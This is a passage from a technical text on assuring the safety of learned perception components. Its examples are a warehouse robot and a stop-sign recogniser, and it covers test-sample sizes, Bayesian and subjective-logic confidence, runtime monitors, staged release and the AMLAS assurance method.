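Testers can sometimes run inputs faster than they would arrive in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their target would take only 16 days. A camera component can process recorded images much faster than new ones arrive in the warehouse, but someone must first record and label enough independent encounters. At 20,000 relevant encounters a year, recording the 3,744 that the robot's component needs would take about ten weeks. Without the scanner, the limit would be one error in 1.25 million encounters, and the recording would take about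 187 years.

Simulation can produce encounters faster. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, published twenty years after their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but noted that the test equipment and whatever decides which outputs are correct then become the sources of doubt. For a camera component, the realism of the simulated images is another. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the common claim that they had set a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ on what anyone can demonstrate, since the feasible limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

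### Evidence that can reduce the number of tests

The calculations above assume that the assessor knows nothing about the component beforehand. Developers can object that their careful process and experience with similar products make this assumption unrealistic. Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much such experience is worth. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes that is 92%, too low to replace a test at 95% confidence. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the earlier ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

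Conservative Bayesian inference uses prior knowledge without requiring the assessor to state a full probability distribution for the failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, describes how the method considers every distribution that fits the assessor's partial knowledge and picks the one that gives the most pessimistic result. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says this knowledge is likely to be limited to a statement such as "the failure rate is below g with probability θ".

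If the system then completes n hours without failure, the most pessimistic case is that its failure rate is exactly g with probability θ, and otherwise only just above the limit p. The confidence that the rate is within the limit is therefore at least

θe^(−gn) ÷ (θe^(−gn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

For a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, suppose the assessor already has some confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁸. The number of failure-free hours needed to reach 95% confidence depends heavily on how strong that prior confidence is:

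| Prior confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁸ | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32.7 million |
| 80% | 17.3 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 94% | 2.1 million |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that the method could reduce testing to a feasible level if confidence is already fairly high. The table supports that, but it also supports Littlewood and Strigini's warning that very strong conclusions need very strong prior beliefs. If confidence starts at 94%, the test adds only one percentage point, so the assessor should spend most of the review checking where the 94% came from.

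For conventional software, one possible source of prior confidence is the belief that a simple, well-checked program contains no faults. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that conservative Bayesian inference supports such claims of perfection. Such claims can't be made for a learned component known to make errors. The same paper describes more recent methods that may help more. One, called confidence bootstrapping, deploys vehicles in stages. The evidence so far has to support failure-free operation for a limited future period, and each safe period then supports a more ambitious next stage. Another uses a vehicle's record before a software change as evidence for its safety afterwards, provided the change can be assumed to be an improvement. Retraining can make a component worse in some situations while improving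 its average performance, so developers would have to defend that assumption with new tests.

Decomposition is the most practical way to reduce testing. The robot's scanner makes the error limit for its AI component 1,000 times less strict, so testers can show within months that the component meets it. But this works only if the scanner and the component fail independently, and Butler and Finelli note that experiments cannot establish independence at very low failure rates. If dust blinded the camera and the scanner together in one of 100,000 encounters, the robot would hit people ten times as often as permitted. Testers would need several million encounters to rule this out by testing alone, so they also need physical reasons to expect independence, such as separate mountings and a scanner that reports when its window is dirty.

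A second neural network is a weaker safeguard than a scanner. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately developed programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for everyone, so when one program fails, the other is more likely to fail too. Two networks that process the same badly lit image have the same problem.

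### The reliability model of Dong and colleagues

A standard test counts the model's output for each input as right or wrong. Dong and colleagues also examine how the model behaves on inputs close to each test input, and weight the result by the operational profile. Their measure is the probability of misclassification per random input (pmi), which corresponds to Pai's failure probability for a network. They demonstrate the calculation on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a model must classify points in a square. The points could represent traffic lights, where mistaking red for green would be dangerous.

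The input space is a square with sides of length 1. Dong and colleagues measure the smallest distance between points with different labels, which is 0.004013, and then divide the square into 62,500 cells (250 × 250) with sides of 0.004. The cells are meant to be small enough that each has only one correct label.

*Estimate the profile.* They use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump of probability over every collected point and adds the bumps together. The height of the sum at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's area, gives the probability that the next input falls into that cell. They assume that the collected points reflect real use, but acknowledge that training data often doesn't, because developers usually collect similar amounts for every class.

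They measure local robustness by drawing random points in each cell and counting how many the model misclassifies. If the cell contains a labelled point, its label counts as correct for the whole cell. If it contains points with different labels, they assume the worst and set the cell's error rate to 1. If it contains no labelled points, the model's majority answer counts as correct.

*Combine the results.* The estimate is the sum over all cells:

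pmi = Σ probability of the cell × error rate in the cell

They also combine the uncertainties of both estimates, assuming that they are independent, and calculate an upper bound at 97.5% confidence.

The next table shows the results for the Siemens data and two other artificial datasets. "Plain average" is the average error rate of all cells without the profile.

| Dataset | Error on test data | Plain average | Estimated pmi | Upper bound |
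|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In the Siemens data, weighting the cells by the profile makes the pmi almost two thirds higher than the plain average. The estimate rises because many inputs fall near the boundary between the classes, where the model makes most of its errors.

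The first column is more worrying. If the test data follow the profile, as the model assumes, the test error rate is a fair estimate of the pmi. Yet it exceeds the upper bound in all three cases, and for the sparse data it is almost ten times as high. Dong and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' robustness on these simple datasets. The rule for empty cells is another likely cause. If a model is consistently wrong throughout an empty cell, its majority answer is wrong, and the calculation records no errors there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a strong assumption where a model has such failure regions. An assessor should trust the higher test error rate until somebody explains the difference.

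The upper bounds also look more precise than they are, because they cover the uncertainty in the two estimates but not the chance that an assumption is wrong. The published bounds follow from the formula only if the values listed as variances are really standard deviations. If they were variances, the bound for the Siemens data would be 0.88%.

### Why images are harder

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 values. Splitting the range of each value in half would create about 10²³⁶ cells, and nobody could examine more than a tiny fraction of them.

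For images, Dong and colleagues therefore use a second network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers and estimate the profile from those. They then examine a random sample of small neighbourhoods around the collected images and calculate a weighted average of the local error rates. On a commonly used set of small colour photographs, each neighbourhood took 6.74 seconds, so 10,000 would take about 19 hours. That is practical, but the calculation now includes only the uncertainty from sampling and omits the uncertainty in the profile and the local error rates.

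The compression may also remove details that matter for safety. In Dong and colleagues' simulated underwater vehicle, it preserved the main features of the objects and blurred the background. A worker's eyes take up only a few pixels, but their direction may show whether he has noticed the robot. Because every neighbourhood surrounds an already collected image, the method can't discover situations missing from the data. Random changes to pixels are also a poor substitute for real variation such as different lighting, which Dong and colleagues list among the open problems.

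Adversarial training trains a model on deliberately disturbed images. In the image experiments, it raised the test error on the colour photographs from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the estimated pmi, an effect that could not be seen from the test error alone. On a physical ground vehicle that recognised traffic signs, the same kind of training reduced the detector's average precision from 0.98 to 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the model less reliable overall. They conclude that reliability depends on both how well a model handles new inputs and how robust it is to small changes in those inputs.

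They doubt that any other reliability model for machine learning achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions. Even so, their reliability model is currently best for finding fragile regions and comparing versions of a machine learning model. The claim that a component meets its limit should rest on a test with independent, representative encounters.

### Doubt about the evidence itself

A statistical confidence level accounts for chance variation in the sample, but not for the possibility that the labels, the profile or the test equipment were wrong. Suppose testers increase their error-free tests from 29,956 to 92,099, which raises their confidence from 95% to 99.99%. If there is a 2% chance that the labels are systematically wrong, the results can't justify more than about 98% confidence, however many tests they add. A second check of the labels might be more useful than the extra 62,000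 tests.

Burton approaches this problem by looking at what causes errors. In his account, a limitation in the training data or the design leaves a weakness in the trained model. A particular kind of input, called a triggering condition, exposes the weakness and leads to a wrong output, which later processing may correct. For the robot, the limitation could be too few night-shift images, and the triggering condition could be poor light.

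Burton argues that testing a component from the outside will typically not be enough to infer that it meets its criterion, because errors are not spread evenly over the inputs. Testers who know which conditions trigger errors can check that the sample contains enough of them. Evidence about the component's weaknesses and about the checks that catch its errors makes the estimated error rate more credible. Burton also notes that a lower permitted rate requires a more precise estimate. The 2022 model does not calculate how much confidence each piece of evidence adds.

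Burton and colleagues later turned to subjective logic, a way of calculating with uncertain beliefs. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of learned components in different situations, cites their work on using it to determine how much performance metrics really contribute to safety and to formalise safety contracts. As *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) explains, an opinion about a claim includes an uncertainty, which is the share of belief that the evidence has not yet committed either way. With r pieces of evidence for the claim, s against it and a prior weight W, usually 2, the standard formulas are:

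belief = r ÷ (r + s + W)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W ÷ (r + s + W)

Suppose the robot's component handles all 3,744 test encounters correctly. The belief that it handles an encounter correctly is 3,744 ÷ 3,746, or 0.9995, and the uncertainty is 0.0005. Reviewers then check 48 of the recordings and find 45 sound and 3 with wrong labels. For the claim that a recording is sound, belief is 0.90, disbelief 0.06 and uncertainty 0.04. Counting half the uncertainty in favour of the claim gives a trust of 0.92 in the test data.

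Subjective logic discounts the test result by this trust:

belief = 0.92 × 0.9995 = 0.9195

uncertainty = 1 − 0.92 × 0.9995 = 0.0805

The uncertainty is now about 150 times as large as before. Testing ten times as many encounters would leave the belief at 0.92, but correcting the labels could raise it considerably.

This method does not produce an error rate. Counting half of the remaining uncertainty as errors would suggest that the component fails in 4% of encounters, which is far too high for one that passed nearly 4,000 tests with mostly correct labels. The result also depends on the prior weight, which the assessor chooses. Raising the weight from 2 to 20 would make the uncertainty from the 3,744 encounters almost ten times as large.

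*Towards a compositional semantics* treats two opinions as independent only if their sources of evidence do not overlap. An accuracy test and a robustness test that use the same images are therefore not independent, because labelling mistakes or a lack of night-shift images would affect both. Combining their results as if they were independent would understate the uncertainty.

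## Runtime checks, limits on use and evidence from operation

A component may exceed its permitted error rate in testing, or that rate may be too low for any feasible test to confirm. In either case, the application can still meet its safety goal if the designers narrow the conditions in which the component operates, give it a less critical role, or add something that catches its errors.

### Narrowing the operating conditions

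In the earlier example, the robot's component exceeded its limit of 0.0008 because it gave false signals in 5% of poorly lit encounters, and 5% of all encounters were poorly lit. In good light, it gave a false signal in only 1 of 10,000 encounters. If the robot always waits for people in poor light, the rate falls to about 0.0001.

The robot then needs a light meter, which can also fail. If the meter overlooks a share m of the poorly lit encounters, the rate is

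0.05 × 0.05 × m + 0.95 × 0.0001

This stays within the limit as long as m is below about 28%. A cheap meter can achieve that, and testers can check it with a dimmer switch.

Some limits on use can't be checked automatically with current technology, according to *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator. Designers may have to choose narrower limits that a monitor can check, or change the surroundings. In the warehouse, adding lamps would be better than fitting a light meter because the robot would no longer have to wait.

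A limit on use also needs a planned response. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what designers should specify for each monitored condition: the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who resolves the event. For the robot, this could read: "The component may judge people only at 100 lux or more. A meter reads the light ten times a second. After half a second below 100 lux, the robot must stop within one second, and the shift supervisor decides when it may continue." At two metres per second, the robot could travel up to three metres in those 1.5 seconds, so the designers have to allow for that distance.

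### Giving the component a less critical role

Adelard's report distinguishes AI that provides information, gives advice, has limited control or acts with full autonomy. Giving the component less control doesn't remove the risk. If it only advises a remote operator whether the robot may drive on, the operator may stop checking its advice after seeing it be right 500 times, or start ignoring it after too many false alarms.

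The designers can also restrict the output so that every possible value is safe. For example, the component could choose only among speeds at which the scanner can always stop the robot before contact. Its errors would then waste time instead of injuring people. According to the report, a random number generator would be just as safe within such bounds, so the developers still have to show that the component is worth using.

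Conventional software can sometimes check an answer that it couldn't have found itself. For example, a simulator might test a route that the AI component proposes before a robot drives it. The component can then be allowed to fail often, provided the simulator reliably rejects the bad routes.

### What a monitor adds

Suppose a component errs once in 1,000 demands and a runtime monitor misses 5% of its errors. If the monitor is equally likely to miss any error, the rate of undetected errors is

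0.001 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁵

or one in 20,000 demands. But some conditions defeat both. If a fifth of the component's errors happen when dust or glare also blinds the monitor, the monitor catches none of those and 95% of the rest:

0.001 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 2.4 × 10⁻⁴

That is almost five times as many undetected errors. Engineers call a condition like this a common cause of failure. Refining the monitor would hardly help, because even one that caught every other error would leave an undetected error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Halving the shared fifth of errors would bring the rate down to 1.45 × 10⁻⁴. The designers should therefore look first for a monitor whose sensor is mounted elsewhere and works on a different physical principle.

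The 5% figure is hard to establish because testers can measure it only on errors, and a good component makes few. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 95% of errors, testers need to see it catch 59 errors without missing any. If the component makes one error in every 1,000 encounters, collecting that many takes about 59,000 encounters. Testers can provoke errors with difficult inputs, but the monitor may catch a larger or smaller share of those than of the errors that occur in use.

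*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, states that evaluators must also consider false alarms, how early the warning comes and the downsides of intervening. At this error rate, the robot's component would make 20 errors a year in its 20,000 encounters with people who are not giving way, and the monitor would catch 19 of them at best. If the monitor raised a false alarm in 2% of all 200,000 encounters, the robot would stop needlessly 4,000 times a year, and a supervisor might well switch the monitor off.

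*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of runtime monitor. The first checks the operating conditions, such as light or location. The second looks for inputs unlike the training data. The third looks for signs that the model is making an error, such as an object that vanishes from one image to the next. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is only a rough substitute for detecting errors, because a model can handle an unfamiliar raincoat correctly and still misjudge a familiar one.

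### Joining test results with runtime evidence

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs and colleagues develop the claim that a component meets its numerical target, one of the two claims in their earlier structure. They support it with separate claims about how the developers derived the target, the test results, use outside the intended scope, the runtime checks and the quality of the data. One formula connects them:

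probability of an unsafe output ≤ e × (1 − s − d) + s × (1 − g)

- e is the upper limit on the component's error rate from testing.
- s is the chance that someone uses it outside its intended scope.
- d is the share of errors within the scope that a runtime check catches.
- g is the share of out-of-scope uses that a runtime check catches.

The formula assumes that the component is always wrong outside its scope, because nobody can test it representatively there. It also leaves out a small term, e × s × d, which makes the result slightly too low. In the example, the difference is about 3 in 10 million, which is too small to matter.

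The example is the stop sign recogniser with a target of 0.002. It was built for German roads, and Kläs and colleagues assume that 0.05% of its uses fall outside that scope, for instance because the car has crossed into France. The component estimates the uncertainty of each output and warns the car when an output may be wrong. These warnings catch 85 of 200 missed signs, or 42.5%, but at 99.99% confidence Kläs and colleagues can claim only 30%. A satellite position check catches 99% of the trips abroad, which make up half of the out-of-scope uses, so the share of out-of-scope uses caught, g, is 0.495.

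Solving the formula for e gives the highest error rate that testing may leave possible:

(0.002 − 0.0005 × 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.0005 − 0.30) ≈ 0.0025

The next table adds one consideration at a time. The last column assumes that one label in 1,000 is wrong and that each wrong label hides an error.

| What the argument includes | Highest permissible e | With wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
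| Use outside the scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Warnings about uncertain outputs | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Position check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

Wrong labels use up 0.001 of the permitted rate, while the warnings add only about 0.0006, so the developers in this example would gain more from perfect labels than from the uncertainty estimates. With only the test results and the wrong labels taken into account, the recogniser must miss fewer than 64 of 100,000 signs instead of fewer than 149.

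The runtime checks also help less than they seem to. If a recogniser misses 200 signs in 100,000, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 0.0026 at 99.99% confidence, so it would fail even with both checks and perfect labels.

The formula does not penalize false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every output would score a perfect d, even though the car could hardly drive. The formula also leaves out the car's response, so someone has to show that the car can react to each warning safely and in time.

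The estimates of s and g are the least certain inputs. Kläs and colleagues derive s partly from expert judgement. They see no reasonable way to measure how well advanced detectors recognise out-of-scope inputs, because nobody has a representative collection of such inputs. They recommend these detectors as a last line of defence but would include only simple checks, such as the position check, in the calculation. Adelard's report adds that a model's own confidence values should never be used as probabilities. Testers avoid this mistake with d because they count how many errors the warnings catch.

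### A monitor tested in simulation

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor that checks a network's output against a written rule. Their framework, FAME, turns the rule into a logical formula and generates a small monitoring program from it. The rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. The program used less than 0.1% as much computing time as the network.

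They ran YOLOv4, a widely used object detector, through 200 scenarios in a driving simulator. Half were ordinary, and half added rain, fog, low sun or street furniture that partly hid people. In the difficult half, the network broke the rule in 31 runs without any warning of its own. The monitor caught 29 of these failures and raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs.

The test shows that a simple program can identify when a detection flickers or disappears. In one run, glare made the network lose a pedestrian for 12 images in a row, and the monitor reacted because someone it had been tracking was gone. But with only 31 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 99%, so the monitor might miss one failure in five. Yang and Wang give an upper limit of 3.6% per run for false alarms. At that rate, a car that meets 30 such situations a day could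 brake unnecessarily about once a day.

In both missed failures, the network had labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the monitor had no pedestrian to track. Yang and Wang propose an extra rule that the network must not label a real pedestrian as a statue. This rule can be checked in the simulator, where the real pedestrians are known, but not by a car on the road. A monitor like this one therefore depends on the network having recognised the person at least once.

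The results also don't show that the car would have avoided anyone, because Yang and Wang report detections but not whether the car then stopped in time. The difficult scenarios were chosen to cause errors, so the 31% is not an error rate for real traffic.

Yang and Wang suggest that a monitor verified to ASIL B could help a network perform an ASIL D function. ISO 26262 allows developers to split an ASIL D requirement into two at ASIL B, but the network would then also have to meet ASIL B, and the network and monitor would have to be independent. A monitor that relies on the network's output to identify what is on the road is not independent of the network.

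### Putting the trust in conventional parts

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues for trusting the AI as little as possible. Assurance for serious risks requires engineers to understand why a component behaves as it does, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for learned components. They therefore surround the AI with guards, which are simpler components that check its behaviour and can override it. Ideally the guards are conventionally engineered, so that assessors can judge them by established methods. For example, an unmanned aircraft may be safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, whatever the AI does.

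The main difficulty for runtime checks is perception. Bloomfield and Rushby divide an AI system into a part that builds a model of its surroundings and a part that decides what to do. Conventional software can check whether a planned path would hit anyone in the model. But if the first part fails to detect a pedestrian, that person isn't in the model and the check passes. Catching this error would require another source of information about what is on the road, and for many tasks only AI can provide it.

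In 2018, a self-driving Uber car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle in Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, "other", bicycle and unknown, and never correctly predicted where she was heading.

A guard without AI has to be crude. Automatic emergency braking reacts to whatever is ahead, but the American Automobile Association found in tests that it was ineffective against sideways collisions at intersections. It may also brake hard for a cardboard box. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layers like those in a nuclear plant, where a control system runs the reactor, a limitation system corrects it early and a shutdown system acts as the last resort. Similarly, a second AI system could slow a car early, so that emergency braking would rarely have to act.

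Modest evidence is enough for the middle layer, because it only has to reduce how often the last layer intervenes. But the last layer can guarantee safety only against hazards it can detect. If it can't detect a car approaching from the side, safety in that situation still depends on the AI.

If the guard is a second AI component, it has to be assessed too. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026), for example, describes a monitor that learns to predict when a detector has missed a person, by comparing the detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose vision model. This may catch many errors, but testers have to measure the monitor's error rate, and the monitor may fail in the same conditions as the detector, such as fog.

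The warehouse robot is an easier case because it can safely stop for any obstacle. Its scanner can't check whether someone is giving way, but it doesn't need to. Designers who can't find an independent check on a component's judgement should therefore look for a way to check for the conditions that lead directly to harm, such as an obstacle in the robot's path.

### Safety performance indicators

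Safety performance indicators measure whether the smaller claims that support the safety argument still hold in operation. Injuries are a poor measure of whether the argument holds, because they should be too rare to provide enough data. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should keep one metre away from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the argument is probably wrong.

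The collision that the safety goal is meant to prevent should happen only once in 50 years, so a more useful indicator for the robot is how often the scanner has to stop it after the component has reported "giving way". At the permitted rate of one false signal in 1,250 encounters, this should happen at most 16 times a year in one warehouse, or four times a quarter. Ten or more stops in a quarter would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so they would justify an investigation.

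The indicator misses some errors, because a person may step aside before the scanner reacts. The company could estimate how many errors it misses by reviewing a random sample of recordings. It should also set the threshold and the response before the robot starts work, because people may later get used to a high count.

### Releasing in stages

Starting with a few machines limits the harm if the safety estimate is wrong. Suppose the component gives 80 false signals a year per warehouse, five times the limit. The scanner fails once in 1,000 times, so the company should expect 0.08 collisions a year from this cause in one warehouse, or four a year in fifty. If it starts with one warehouse, it will see about 20 scanner stops in the first quarter instead of the four expected at the limit, and the expected number of collisions by then is only 0.02.

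Bloomfield and Rushby use conservative Bayesian inference to justify a staged release. If engineers are 95% confident that a system contains no faults and it then runs for 10,000 hours without failure, they can expect another 100,000 hours without failure. That may cover a small fleet's first year, which then provides evidence for the next. The result depends mostly on the initial confidence, so the method suits a conventional guard better than a learned component.

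The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects that a staged release based only on tests and accumulating experience is unsound, and that early users bear a greater risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that early users bear a greater risk but consider this ethically acceptable if the initial risk is already tolerable and experience then reduces the estimated risk further. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) cites an argument by Bishop and colleagues that gradual release is inevitable because every safety claim made beforehand has a real chance of being wrong.

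The reply holds only if the risk is tolerable for each person. A small first fleet keeps the total number of injuries low, but it doesn't reduce the risk to the worker who packs boxes beside the first robot. The limit on individual risk has to apply from the first day, even if the robot must drive more slowly to meet it.

### Deciding to deploy under uncertainty

Self-driving cars raise the same problem. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, describe a circular dependency in which only large-scale use can remove the uncertainty about safety, but the uncertainty is too great to justify large-scale use. They imagine a developer with ten billion simulated miles, based on 100 million miles of recorded driving and checked by ten million miles of road tests. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in the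 recordings. If there are 200 kinds of such events, about 74 will be missing, and the fleet will meet one of these every 1.4 million miles on average.

They propose to allow deployment if four things are in place:

- As much analysis, simulation and testing as is reasonably practicable gives grounds to expect acceptable safety.
- The developers have followed established engineering practice, including existing standards for the conventional parts.
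- Safety performance indicators and reports of near misses lead to corrections before accidents accumulate.
- The company has a strong and transparent safety culture.

Koopman and Wagner reject the argument that a developer may start with low quality because later updates will fix the bugs. They also accept that the risk may turn out higher than desired.

That admission leads to the main objection, that the proposal exposes the public to the cars before anyone has shown them to be safe. Pedestrians, unlike passengers, cannot opt out. The strongest reply is that human drivers also kill people, so waiting for proof means more deaths if the cars are safer. However, nobody knows yet whether they are.

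An expected value can also hide a serious possibility. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a robot causes 0.01 collisions a year and a 10% chance that it causes 0.1. The expected number is 0.019, just within the limit of 0.02, but the higher rate is five times the limit. The proposal is much easier to defend if the first stage would be tolerable even at the higher rate and the indicators would quickly reveal it. Safety culture is a weaker safeguard, because an assessor can hardly measure it and commercial pressure can erode it.

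In a later paper, Koopman and Widen argue that reducing overall harm isn't enough to make automated cars acceptable. They say the cars must also not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in ways that would count as negligent in a human.

### Changed conditions and retrained models

Evidence also goes out of date even if the component doesn't change. In the stop sign example, Kläs and colleagues assume that the chance of out-of-scope use grows over time as signs and streets change. If testing has shown an error rate of at most 0.0015 and the recogniser has no runtime checks, the argument holds only until that chance reaches about 0.0005. An assessor can therefore ask for an expiry date, after which the developers must repeat the estimate.

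Some changes stay within the intended scope, such as a larger share of poorly lit encounters in winter. The company should therefore record how often each condition occurs and compare the shares with those assumed in the test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends watching for gradual signs of trouble, such as more frequent interventions by the safety functions. It warns that monitors can fail too, for instance through outdated information or too many alerts, and that local protection must keep working when a remote service fails.

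Retraining invalidates more evidence than a conventional software update. Engineers can often show that a bug fix leaves the rest of a program unaffected. According to Adelard's report, changes to the data or the training alter a model in ways that nobody can feasibly predict, and developers should expect new errors as well as fewer old ones. For the robot, this means:

| Evidence | After retraining | After moving the same model to another warehouse |
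|---|---|---|
| Safety goals and system target | Still valid | Review them, because the people and hazards may differ |
| Component's error rate | Test again with unseen encounters | Reweight the old results, and test any new conditions |
| Monitor's detection rate | Measure again, because the errors are different | Measure again |
| Scanner's reliability | Still valid | Check for new sources of dust and glare |
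| Record of safe operation | Counts only if the new model is shown to be no worse | Counts only as far as the conditions are alike |

When developers retrain a component, they can easily overlook how this changes the share of errors its monitor catches. In the earlier example, the component made 20 errors a year, four of which also blinded the monitor. The monitor missed 5% of the other 16, so 4.8 errors a year went undetected. Suppose retraining halves the errors to ten but removes none of those four. The monitor then misses the four and 5% of the remaining six, or 4.3 a year. Developers who assumed that it still caught 76% of all errors would expect it to miss only 2.4.

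## Building and reviewing the safety argument

There is no accepted checklist for a learned component, so the developers have to write down why their evidence shows the component is acceptably safe, and the assessor has to judge this reasoning as well as the documents. The written reasoning is called an assurance case, or a safety case when it concerns safety.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

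*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence is an item, such as a test report, that establishes facts. An argument is the rule that connects evidence or smaller claims to the claim they support.

Engineers usually draw a case as a tree in one of two notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has one type of box for each part of its name. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) has equivalent boxes for goals, strategies and solutions, and adds boxes for context, assumptions and justifications. The choice matters little to an assessor, though GSN's assumption boxes make it easier to find what the developers have assumed.

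A small case for the warehouse robot could look like this:

1. Claim: The robot is acceptably safe among people in this warehouse.
2. Argument: The chosen criterion allows one collision in 50 years. (A separate branch argues that the risk is also ALARP.)
3. Claim: The robot hits someone in at most one of a million encounters with people who are not giving way. This assumes 20,000 such encounters a year.
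4. Argument: The robot hits someone only if its brakes fail, or if the component wrongly reports "giving way" and the scanner also fails to stop the robot. This assumes that the component and the scanner fail independently.
5. Claims: The brakes fail in at most 2 of 10 million encounters, the scanner in at most 1 of 1,000, and the component in at most 1 of 1,250.
6. Evidence for the claim about the component: A test report records no false signals in 3,744 independent encounters, which supports the limit with 95% confidence.

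The test report supports only one of the three claims in step 5. The brakes and the scanner need their own reports. The test report also needs evidence that the labels were correct, that the test encounters resembled those in the warehouse, and that the developers installed the model they tested.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, the University of York's method, gives developers a ready-made structure for the part of the safety case on the learned component. Each stage of the method comes with a GSN pattern, an argument with blanks that the developers fill in. Hawkins and colleagues published AMLAS as guidance in 2021, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version.

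| Stage | What enters | What leaves | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its surroundings and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment. |
| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements and the system descriptions | Measurable requirements on the model, and a check that they are valid | The model's requirements capture the intent of the component's requirements. |
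| 3. Data | The model's requirements | Data requirements; separate data for development, internal tests and verification | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the model. |
| 4. Learning | The model's requirements, development data and internal test data | The model, a log of design decisions and internal test results | The developers built the model in a suitable way. |
| 5. Verification | The model, its requirements and verification data the developers have not used | Test results and, where feasible, mathematical proofs | The model meets its requirements on new inputs. |
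| 6. Deployment | The model, the target hardware and software, and an integration test plan | A log of deployment assumptions and the integration test results | The installed component still meets its safety requirements. |

Developers can return to an earlier stage whenever a later one reveals a problem. The journal version expands stage 6 by having developers record their assumptions about the target hardware and software and check them before testing the integration.

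Paterson and colleagues illustrate the method with a stop sign detector. In stage 1, they require the detector to find a sign on the car's path in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of the sign. False detections must occur in less than 1% of images, and the detector must place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. In stage 2, they translate all three requirements into a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and the accuracy of the boxes drawn around signs. The detector must reach this score in rain, fog and glare, and when up to half of the sign is hidden.

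That translation lets a detector pass stage 2 without meeting the stage 1 requirements. A detector that finds 92% of signs, with accurate boxes and no false detections, scores about 0.92 and passes, although stage 1 requires it to find 95%. Paterson and colleagues ask developers to show that the score guarantees the original requirements, and warn that a single value is rarely enough to define safe performance. An assessor should require the developers to show this and, in this case, ask for three separate limits.

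The later stages show the kinds of problems the method can uncover. The example's images come from Germany, so the developers have to remove signs that do not apply on British roads. They find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. In stage 6, the car's computer requires a smaller software library that stores the network's weights less precisely. The developers then have to repeat the verification on that computer because the installed network differs slightly from the one they tested.

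### What AMLAS leaves to the assessor

Hawkins and colleagues treat acceptable risk targets as an input to AMLAS, so domain experts or regulations have to determine how safe the component must be. They say the targets can come from an existing system, existing standards, or the views of people who know the application. The argument pattern then includes an explicit assumption that the system's safety process has correctly identified the component's requirements.

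A wrong threshold therefore passes through all six stages without causing a contradiction. Suppose the robot's developers enter a limit of 1 in 50 false signals instead of 1 in 1,250. They can still collect suitable data, train carefully and pass every test. With a scanner that fails once in 1,000 times, false signals would then cause 0.4 collisions a year, 20 times the total that the criterion allows.

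The assumption can also fail because nobody thought of a hazard. Developers had applied AMLAS to a prostate cancer system, but Paterson and colleagues report that clinical use revealed a hazard missed during the design stages. The system could correctly classify tissue as cancerous but mark too little of it on the tissue map.

For Stage 5, Paterson and colleagues want verification data to be challenging and to over-represent difficult cases. Testing on such data is debug testing, which doesn't measure the error rate in use. To support the claim that the robot's component errs in at most 1 of 1,250 encounters, the assessor also needs a sample drawn at random from real encounters.

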